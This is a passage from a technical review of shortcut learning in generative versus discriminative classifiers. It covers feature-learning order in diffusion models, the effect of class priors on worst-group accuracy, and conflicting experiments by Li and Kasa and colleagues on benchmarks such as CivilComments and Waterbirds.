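Wang and Pehlevan also solved the equations for deeper linear networks and for linear convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at every position in the input. In a two-layer linear network, the response to each direction stays small, then rises along an S-shaped curve at a time proportional to $1/v$. A convolution with a filter as wide as the input learns waves of different frequencies according to the same law, but faster. A small filter first learns the high-variance patterns of small patches, but the theory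 makes no clear prediction for whole images.

They then trained nonlinear diffusion models and tracked the variance of the generated samples along each principal component of the data. They fitted the time at which each component emerged to a power of its variance, $v^{-\alpha}$. The linear theory predicts $\alpha=1$. The last column gives the delay implied by the fitted exponent for a component with a hundredth of another's variance.

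| Training data | Network | Exponent $\alpha$ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 256 dimensions | Fully connected | 1.08 | 145 times |
| Faces, components whose variance had to rise | Fully connected | 0.48 | 9 times |
| Faces, components whose variance had to fall | Fully connected | 0.35 | 5 times |
| Faces, components whose variance had to rise | Convolutional U-Net | about 0 | none |

The fully connected networks produced the outlines of faces first and the details later. The convolutional U-Net, the usual design for image diffusion, began with small coherent patches, and components of very different variance appeared together. Wang and Pehlevan think this is because changing a local filter affects many frequencies at once. Convolutional networks with 4 channels learned more slowly and in a clearer order than those with 128 channels, which learned nearly all components at once.

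Li and colleagues' image classifiers are diffusion models built on a U-Net, so the variance law may hardly apply to them. Wang and Pehlevan suggest the law could matter more for newer models that first compress images into 64 or more channels.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

A U-Net can still learn in an order based on something other than variance. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs and repeatedly tested it on "clones" of the dataset. One clone consisted of random Gaussian images with the same mean as the photographs, and another matched both their mean and covariance. If the network removes noise equally well from a clone and from real photographs, it isn't yet using anything that the clone lacks.

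For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the U-Net did as well on the clone with matching mean and covariance as on the photographs. During those steps it used only the average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels. After that, its loss on real photographs fell below its loss on the clone, as it began to use higher-order structure such as edges. The same sequence appeared on CelebA.

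To explain the delay, Bardone and colleagues analyzed data with two special directions, $u$ and $v$ (here a direction, not a variance):

$$x=\sqrt{\beta_u}\,\lambda\,u+\sqrt{\beta_v}\,\nu\,v+z .$$

The strengths $\beta_u$ and $\beta_v$ are constants, $\lambda$ is Gaussian, $\nu$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $z$ is noise. The data vary more along $u$ than along other directions, so the covariance reveals $u$. Along $v$, the noise is reduced to keep the total variance the same as in an ordinary direction, so only higher-order statistics can reveal $v$.

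They trained a denoiser with a single neuron, using a new example at every step. Training pulls the neuron's weight vector towards $u$ in proportion to its overlap with $u$, and towards $v$ in proportion to the cube of its overlap with $v$. A randomly chosen weight vector in $d$ dimensions has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with any given direction. In 1,024 dimensions, the size of a small grayscale photograph, the overlap with $u$ therefore starts at about 1/32, and the cube of the overlap with $v$ starts at about 1/32,768.

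As a result, the denoiser learns $u$ from slightly more than $d$ examples but needs at least about $d^3$ to learn $v$. For $d=1{,}024$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a thousand examples for $u$ and a billion for $v$. The real U-Net moved beyond pairwise statistics far sooner. Bardone and colleagues attribute the gap to their idealized data, in which the higher-order structure is completely isolated.

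They also proved that $v$ becomes much easier to find if $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are positively correlated. The covariance then contains a trace of $v$, and a denoiser that has found $u$ gets pulled towards $v$. If the starting overlaps have matching signs, slightly more than $d$ examples are enough to find both. A shortcut and a core feature are correlated through the label, so a simple shortcut might help a generative model *detect* a complex core feature, whereas in gradient starvation the shortcut hinders learning it. The model could still predict the core feature from the shortcut instead of from the label.

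Language models learn in a similar order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that language models first fit the frequencies of short word sequences and learn more complex structure later. *Position* cites evidence that, early in training, part of the network learns to predict each token from the one before it. It also raises the possibility that networks favor simple patterns only because those patterns are frequent.

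### Limits to longer training

The linear denoiser has a weight for every direction and unlimited data, but a model with too little capacity may never learn a weak direction. For example, the linear model that had to compress two features into one number discarded the weaker one. Similarly, in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019), whether a linear variational autoencoder uses a direction depends critically on the assumed noise level in the data, and the likelihood itself can be higher when the model does not use that direction.

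Training can also get stuck. Bardone and colleagues' theory fixes the length of the neuron's weights. Without that constraint, and with no help from the covariance, many common activation functions make the weights shrink towards zero, so the neuron never learns $v$. Wide two-layer networks trained with Adam did not have this problem in their experiments.

A fixed dataset also limits how long training remains useful. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found in *First Learn, Then Memorize* that very wide diffusion networks learn the general features of the data first and the individual training examples much later. As the training set grows, memorization starts later while the time needed to learn general features hardly changes, which leaves more time for weak features. In their theory, more data also lets the network learn higher-order statistics before it starts to memorize.

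They tested this on a U-Net trained with 256 CelebA photographs. After 10,000 steps, about half of its generated pictures were near-copies of training photographs. A penalty that acted only on the weakest directions reduced that share to zero without raising the test loss. But a core feature as weak as those directions would be suppressed along with the memorization. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a less sharp boundary. On data with a hierarchy of features, networks trained on different samples learned the simple levels in much the same way, but what they learned of the finer structure depended on their training examples.

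Li and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution. This rule may stop training before the model learns a core feature that matters mainly on rare minority examples. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, found that diffusion models tend to learn and memorize high-variance classes first, although a large enough difference in class sizes can reverse the order. A model may therefore memorize one class before it has properly learned another, so one stopping time may not suit every class. Their theory used Gaussian classes and a simplified network, and U-Nets trained on pictures of clothing behaved similarly.

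### An exception, and the role of the optimizer

Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct 16-by-16 grids from the Ising model, a physical model of magnetism in which each cell points up or down and neighbors tend to point the same way. In networks that compressed each grid to eight numbers, the errors along the top 13 principal components fell "mostly simultaneously" rather than in order of variance.

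The same networks did learn large-scale structure before small-scale structure, reproducing the average of the whole grid first and the boundaries between regions only later. In the shallower networks, the large-scale averages then became somewhat less accurate as the details improved, apparently because eight numbers could not encode both. The deepest networks often stalled, and some produced the same output for every input. Weinmann and Klopotek say the behavior of the components needs further study. The networks were also autoencoders, not diffusion models, so the result shows only that learning in order of variance is not universal.

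The optimizer might be part of the explanation. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, compared optimizers on deep linear networks and found that plain gradient descent delays weak directions, while some other methods let them emerge much earlier. One of these methods uses only the sign of each gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount per step. In the linear denoiser with a noise variance of 0.01, the two weights must grow from zero to 0.9999 and 0.99. Sign-based steps would get them there at almost the same time, mostly removing the 99-fold delay.

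Weinmann and Klopotek used Adam, which behaves somewhat like a sign-based method, but that probably doesn't fully explain their result. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026), a version of Adam recovered directions in order of strength, while Muon, which evens out the directions within each update, spread its progress across more of them. The calculation with signs also assumes that each feature has its own parameter. Bardone and colleagues trained their U-Net with Adam, and it still learned simple statistics first.

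### When the shortcut comes first

Most of these models never receive a label, so the results say more about when a model learns a feature than about when it connects the feature to the label. In the linear denoiser, the simplest way to include the label is to add an offset $b\,y$ to the estimate. If the class means are $\pm\mu$, the offset changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{d\tau}=-2\eta\,\big(b-(1-w)\mu\big).$$

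The variance affects this only through $w$. At high noise, $w$ stays near zero, and the denoiser learns the label's effect on faint and strong features at the same relative pace. The denoiser therefore does not necessarily learn a faint core feature late if that feature simply makes certain pixels brighter under one label.

The greater risk comes from a core feature that the network must first learn to detect. In Waterbirds, the background fills most of the picture, and water and land differ in average color. The bird is smaller, and its shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels. A generative model will probably learn the background early and the bird's shape late. Han and colleagues' denoiser would likewise favor the stronger of two equally frequent signals.

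Once a model can predict the core feature from the shortcut, it also gains less by linking the core feature to the label. The model may therefore be slow to detect the core feature and then slow to link it to the label.

In CelebA, a generative model may learn hair color, the core feature, before gender. Hair covers a large area and its color affects the average pixel values, while the differences between men's and women's faces are often subtler. This fits with the results of Li and colleagues, whose model soon became more accurate than it could have been using gender alone.

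The order in which a generative model learns features can also help against shortcuts that are tiny but highly predictive, such as the single pixel that Jacobsen and colleagues added to handwritten digits. Unlike cross-entropy, a denoising loss gives that pixel no priority, because it is a very small part of the picture. But this advantage lasts only until the model learns the pixel. Bayes' rule will then give the pixel a great deal of weight, because it agrees with the label in every training example.

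## Experiments that compare the two objectives on trained networks

The theory does not settle whether a generative network will learn the core feature, link it to the label and give it enough weight. Li et al. and Kasa et al. both tested this by training text classifiers on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or harmless, and reached opposite conclusions.

### One architecture and three objectives

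Li and colleagues trained the same autoregressive transformer with three objectives, keeping the architecture and the number of parameters fixed.

| Training objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y\mid x)$: predict the label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$: predict the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| $p(x\mid y)$: predict the text from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

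The network in the middle row modeled every word of a comment but did no better on the worst group than the network that predicted only the label, so modeling the input is not enough by itself. Either the network has to be given the label while it models the text, or the gain in the last row comes from how a generative classifier turns likelihoods into a decision.

The drop in average accuracy suggests that the decision rule matters a lot. About 89% of the comments are harmless, so a program that called every comment harmless would beat the generative classifier's 79.8%. As Li and colleagues describe it, their text classifier picks the label under which the text has the lowest loss. This rule leaves out the prior, $p(y)$, while the other two networks, despite having matched architectures, learn from the labels that toxic comments are rare.

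A rough calculation shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a Gaussian in each class, with equal variances and means 1.8 standard deviations apart, and 11.4% of comments are toxic. With the correct prior, this classifier has an average accuracy of 91.4%, the same as the discriminative network. The table keeps the scores fixed and changes only the classifier's prior odds against "toxic".

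| Assumed odds against "toxic" | Average accuracy | Accuracy on toxic comments | Accuracy on harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 to 1 (correct) | 91.4% | 40.6% | 97.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 90.7% | 55.2% | 95.3% |
| 1 to 1 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Dropping the prior costs this classifier about 10 points of average accuracy, close to the 11.6 points in the experiment, and doubles its accuracy on toxic comments. The worst group of a standard classifier on this dataset is almost certainly a group of toxic comments, because the classifier calls nearly everything harmless. So the change of prior could produce a gain as large as the 26 points in the experiment even if the generative network had learned nothing new about toxicity. (The calculation ignores differences between groups. With equal priors, the worst group might be harmless comments that mention an identity.)

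### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues also compared diffusion and autoregressive classifiers with several discriminative methods on five datasets, training all the classifiers from scratch. The table gives average accuracy on familiar data, then accuracy on the worst group, on new data, or both, depending on the dataset. The class-balanced classifier is trained on each label equally often.

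| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Class-balanced | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 90.8% / 31.6% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 94.1% / 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 39.3% / 26.1% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 90.1% / 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier has the highest second figure on every dataset. On CelebA and CivilComments, though, class balancing closes most of the gap. The balanced classifier comes within 0.5 points of the generative one on CelebA and within 3.3 points on CivilComments, and it has better average accuracy on both. The diffusion classifier also picks the label with the lowest error, without using a prior. On CelebA, this means that the evidence from a man's hair has to outweigh odds of 8.4 to 1 against blond, instead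 of 48 to 1.

Class balance can't explain the generative classifier's lead of nearly 48 points on Waterbirds. Two methods that give extra weight to examples that are difficult for another network had worst-group accuracies of 28.9% and 32.9% there, no better or barely better than plain cross-entropy. But the discriminative networks were weak compared with those in the margin-control experiments of Puli and colleagues, where plain cross-entropy reached about 70% on the worst group. Much of the difference is probably due to training the weaker networks from scratch on 4,795 images.

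Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy under each shift against average accuracy for many training runs. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly Camelyon17, the generative classifiers were more accurate under the shift than discriminative classifiers with the same average accuracy, an advantage called effective robustness. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they fell on the same trend line as the discriminative classifiers, but further along it.

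These plots make the evidence harder to interpret. On CelebA and CivilComments, a different prior could produce the apparent robustness, because it lowers average accuracy while raising accuracy on the rarer label. A different prior could not plausibly explain such a large gain on Waterbirds, but the worst-group accuracy there is about what one would expect of a classifier with that average accuracy. The generative classifier may have overfitted less.

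Model size is unlikely to explain the difference. The diffusion network had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative image network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first increase in their size helped. On CivilComments the generative network was smaller than the discriminative one, with 42 million parameters against 67 million. Larger generative networks did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a generative network 5.5 times as large did worse on the new hospital.

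The diffusion networks also used a pretrained encoder, which compresses each image before the network models it. Replacing it with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the discriminative accuracy. The same change raised accuracy on the new hospital in Camelyon17 from 90.8% to 93.8%. The encoder therefore explains part of the Waterbirds result but not the overall pattern.

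### A neural density model on Gaussian data

Kasa and colleagues wanted to compare two classifiers that differ only in their objective. They generated data with a core feature, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and between 2 and 64 noise features. The shortcut varies around each of its two typical values, unlike the one in Li and colleagues' artificial data.

The experiment compared two networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary fully connected classifier, with 17,410 parameters. The other was a density model called MADE, with 18,440 parameters, which learns $p(x\mid y)$ by predicting each feature from the label and the features before it. For each feature, MADE outputs the mean and variance of a single Gaussian. Both used the same optimizer and the same stopping rule, based on validation accuracy.

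The MLP had better average and worst-group accuracy than MADE at every training-set size. Its decision boundary was nearly straight and followed the core feature, while MADE's was curved and put many minority examples on the wrong side. As the researchers added noise features, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the MLP's hardly changed. Making the core feature cleaner relative to the shortcut helped the MLP but had little effect on MADE.

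They say the failure occurs because minority examples are rare in their class, so the density model gives them a low likelihood and misclassifies them. That explanation is incomplete, because the classifier compares likelihoods across classes. A landbird on water is unusual for a landbird, but a good model would give the picture an even lower likelihood under "waterbird".

MADE's single Gaussians are a more specific weakness. Within each class, the shortcut has two peaks, a large one at the usual value and a small one at the opposite value. If the peaks are at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best single Gaussian for the positive class has a mean of $0.8\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma^2+0.36\mu^2$. At its usual value, the shortcut then contributes

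$$\frac{1.6\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2+0.36\,\mu^2}$$

to the log-odds. When $\sigma$ is zero, this is the 4.44 that LDA gave a two-valued shortcut.

| Width of each peak, $\sigma/\mu$ | Exact contribution | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 4.44 |
| 0.25 | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.18 |

The single Gaussian overstates the shortcut's evidence when the peaks are narrow and slightly understates it when they overlap. Kasa and colleagues don't give the variances, so it is unclear how much this error contributed.

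It can't be the whole explanation. The two classes are mirror images, so the best model with single Gaussians has a straight boundary. It also gives more weight to a cleaner core feature and no weight to noise. MADE did none of these things, so it was far from the best model of its kind. Small errors in how it modeled each of the 64 noise features under the two labels would add up in the log-odds. Stopping when validation accuracy levels off may also have ended training before MADE had fitted the densities.

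Accuracy close to chance also points more to a poor density model than to shortcut learning. If the shortcut's peaks are well separated, a classifier that used only the shortcut would still be right about 90% of the time on ordinary test data. Kasa and colleagues point out that MADE had more parameters than the MLP when there were many noise features (42,372 against 25,346 with 64 noise features). That rules out a shortage of parameters as the cause, but MADE may still have fit the data poorly.

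The experiment is still a reason for caution about the second and third claims. Every practical generative classifier is an imperfect density model, and this one had only a few features to model. The likelihood loss rewarded it for learning all of them, yet it classified worse than a network that didn't have to learn most of them.

The researchers repeated the comparison with small transformers that treat each feature as a token. The discriminative transformer processes all the features together, while the generative one processes them in order and predicts each with a Gaussian. The discriminative transformer again had higher worst-group accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on MADE's architecture. But the generative transformer's outputs were still Gaussian, so it may also have fit the shortcut poorly.

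### Writing style as a shortcut

Kasa and colleagues ran a test on text using SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They had a language model rewrite the sentences in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. The share of training sentences that paired positive sentiment with slang or negative sentiment with Shakespearean English ranged from 50% to 90%. In the test set, the styles were random.

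They compared BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions and here predicts the label, with GPT-2, an autoregressive transformer used as a generative classifier. GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy at every strength of the shortcut, and the gap grew as the shortcut became stronger. At 90% strength, GPT-2 scored near zero and BERT about 27%. Both scores were below the 50% expected from guessing, so both classifiers relied heavily on style.

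The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both, presumably on data in which the styles still correlate with the labels. The figure can't refer to the test set with random styles, because each of the four combinations of style and sentiment would make up about a quarter of that set, and getting one entirely wrong would limit overall accuracy to about 75%.

GPT-2's result could mean that it counts the same evidence many times. After a few words of Shakespearean English, a good model of $p(x\mid y)$ gives further archaic words a similar probability under either label, so another "thou" hardly changes the log-odds. The style as a whole should then add about 2.2 to the log-odds if it agrees with the label 90% of the time. If GPT-2 instead counts each archaic word as new evidence for "negative", the style can add far more than that in a long sentence, and the words that carry the sentiment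 are unlikely to outweigh it.

Kasa and colleagues considered whether GPT-2 might just be bad at processing Shakespearean English. They argue that this would cause errors on both positive and negative Shakespearean sentences, whereas the errors were concentrated where style and sentiment conflicted. The argument is reasonable, but the pretrained BERT and GPT-2 models also differ in size (about 110 million and 137 million parameters), in how they process text and in their pretraining tasks. The researchers say that this comparison can't establish the cause.

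### The conflict on CivilComments

On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues also tested two generative-style alternatives: GPT-2 with the label after the text, and a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and treats the label as one more hidden word. They trained networks of three sizes from scratch, with about 3, 30 and 120 million parameters, and also used pretrained networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

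| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, predicting only the label | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Masked language model, label last | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

Both small models had an average accuracy of 88.6%, which a classifier gets by calling every comment harmless, so the two zeros are not evidence about shortcuts. At the other sizes, GPT-2 did worst with the label first, and moving the label to the end raised its worst-group accuracy by 8 to 26 points.

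The two GPT-2 rows matter most because they compare the same architecture at the same size and directly contradict Li and colleagues, who found 61.4% with the label first and 35.4% with the label last. With their large models, Kasa and colleagues found 36.7% and 54.0%, respectively.

Li and colleagues' generative classifier averaged 79.8% accuracy and Kasa and colleagues' averaged 90.0%, so the second must have labeled far fewer comments toxic. Its two accuracies, 90.0% and 36.7%, are close to those of Li and colleagues' *discriminative* network, 91.4% and 35.7%.

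Differences between the two procedures could explain this. Kasa and colleagues write that their rule assumes equal priors, but their formula adds up the log-probabilities of the whole sequence, including the label token at the start. If the code did the same, the score would include the prior. Their small model also apparently labeled every comment harmless, which would be unlikely with equal priors. They chose which version of each network to keep by weighted F1, which depends mostly on the more common label. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which counts both labels equally.

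The results with the label last are harder to reconcile. Average accuracy was nearly the same in the two experiments, 91.7% and 92.1%, but worst-group accuracy differed by 19 points. A modest difference in the decision threshold could explain much of that gap. In the calculation above, changing the assumed odds from 7.8:1 to 4:1 raised accuracy on toxic comments by 15 points and lowered average accuracy by less than one point. But Kasa and colleagues also used a network about three times as large as Li and colleagues' largest autoregressive model, and trained each text model with only one random seed.

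Differences of this size also occur between networks with the same objective. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an encoder trained with plain cross-entropy reached 53.3% on the worst group, while the autoregressive transformer trained on $p(y\mid x)$ reached 35.7%. Architecture, tuning and model selection together account for this 18-point difference, which is about two-thirds of the gain they attribute to the generative objective.

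### Checks that would separate the explanations

The effect of the prior is the easiest to test because no new training is needed. Researchers could vary the assumed prior for each trained network and plot worst-group accuracy against average accuracy. If the generative and discriminative curves coincide, the two networks separate toxic from harmless comments equally well, and only their thresholds differ. If the generative curve is higher, the network learned something useful about the worst group from the generative objective. Reporting accuracy for every group would also show whether a gain on toxic comments is accompanied by a loss on harmless comments about the same people.

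Li and colleagues' matched experiment also lacks a class-balanced version. Training the same transformer on $p(y\mid x)$ with balanced classes, and doing the same for the version with the label last, would separate the effect of the objective from that of class imbalance. Every network would need the same selection rule and several random seeds.

For the Gaussian data, MADE could output a mixture of two Gaussians for each feature, which would let it represent the shortcut correctly. Using held-out likelihood to decide when to stop training would give it a better chance of fitting the densities. Because the data are synthetic, the researchers can also compute the exact probabilities and compare both networks with the ideal classifier. If the improved MADE came close to that classifier, its earlier failure was due to the form of its outputs or to poor fitting. If it still fell far short while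 the MLP did not, the result would be much stronger evidence against the generative objective.

The SST-2 experiment needs a GPT-2 that predicts only the label. Comparing it with the generative GPT-2 would avoid the differences in architecture and pretraining that complicate the comparison with BERT.

### Further tests on images

*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* includes some of these controls. It reports results for transformers trained from scratch on three of the same image datasets. The discriminative baselines include class balancing and the margin-control loss σ-stitch. The autoregressive models split each image into 256 tokens. One model always reads the tokens row by row. Another can read them in any order, and its score for a label is the average over 20 random orders. The table gives results for the larger of two model sizes.

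| Model | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | FMoW, worst group on new data | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.9% | 35.9% | 14.0% | 53.8% |
| Class-balanced | 91.4% | 45.3% | 13.0% | 54.3% |
| σ-stitch | 92.2% | 41.9% | not tested | 67.7% |
| Diffusion | 90.4% | 59.6% | 27.4% | 52.5% |
| Autoregressive, row by row | 89.3% | 59.4% | 18.9% | 50.1% |
| Autoregressive, random orders | 92.0% | 63.9% | 27.3% | 76.3% |

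On CelebA, the model with random orders beats the class-balanced classifier by almost 19 points on the worst group and is slightly more accurate on average. A shift in the prior alone would not normally improve both, so this is better evidence for the generative approach than the CivilComments result. The model also beats σ-stitch, a discriminative loss designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

But the discriminative transformers may have been poor baselines. Li and colleagues' class-balanced convolutional network reached 94.1% average accuracy and 68.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, better than every model in this table on both measures. On FMoW, their plain cross-entropy network reached 27.5% worst-group accuracy, about the same as the best generative models in the table. Which objective appears better can therefore depend on the choice of discriminative architecture.

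Generative classifiers varied widely on Camelyon17. The diffusion transformer did no better than plain cross-entropy on the new hospital, although Li and colleagues' diffusion network had led by 12.5 points. Two autoregressive models of $p(x\mid y)$ differed by 26 points depending on the order in which they read the image. An analysis on ImageNet suggests a reason. With a single order, the scores depended mostly on a few parts of the object, even though the model predicted every token. Averaging over many orders brought in more of the object's shape.

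Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) also tested an artificial shortcut, using synthetic brain scans, in *Does a diffusion-based generative classifier avoid shortcut learning in medical image analysis?*, which they describe as an initial investigation. According to *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), an earlier paper from Kasa and colleagues' group, the results support the view that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts. Synthetic scans let researchers control the shortcut exactly, but they may lack much of the unrelated variation that makes real images difficult for a generative classifier.

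Other experiments test changes in image style or quality without isolating a shortcut. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which gradually adds changes such as snow or a cartoon style to images, a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average. An ordinary supervised transformer lost 7, and one first trained to fill in hidden parts of images lost 5. The diffusion classifier fell further behind as the changes became stronger.

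*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* found that robustness can differ between types of generative model. On sketches of 100 ImageNet classes, a diffusion classifier scored 53.7%, ahead of most discriminative networks, while an autoregressive classifier scored 34.0% and a flow-based one 14.6%. The paper suggests that the diffusion model's robustness comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective itself.

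The model with random orders counts against that suggestion. It is not trained to remove noise from images, but its largest version scored 45.9% on sketches of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with 36.7% for a diffusion classifier of similar size. The researchers added slight noise to its inputs to make it less sensitive to small changes, but a smaller version scored about the same on sketches without the added noise (40.9%) as with it (40.6%).
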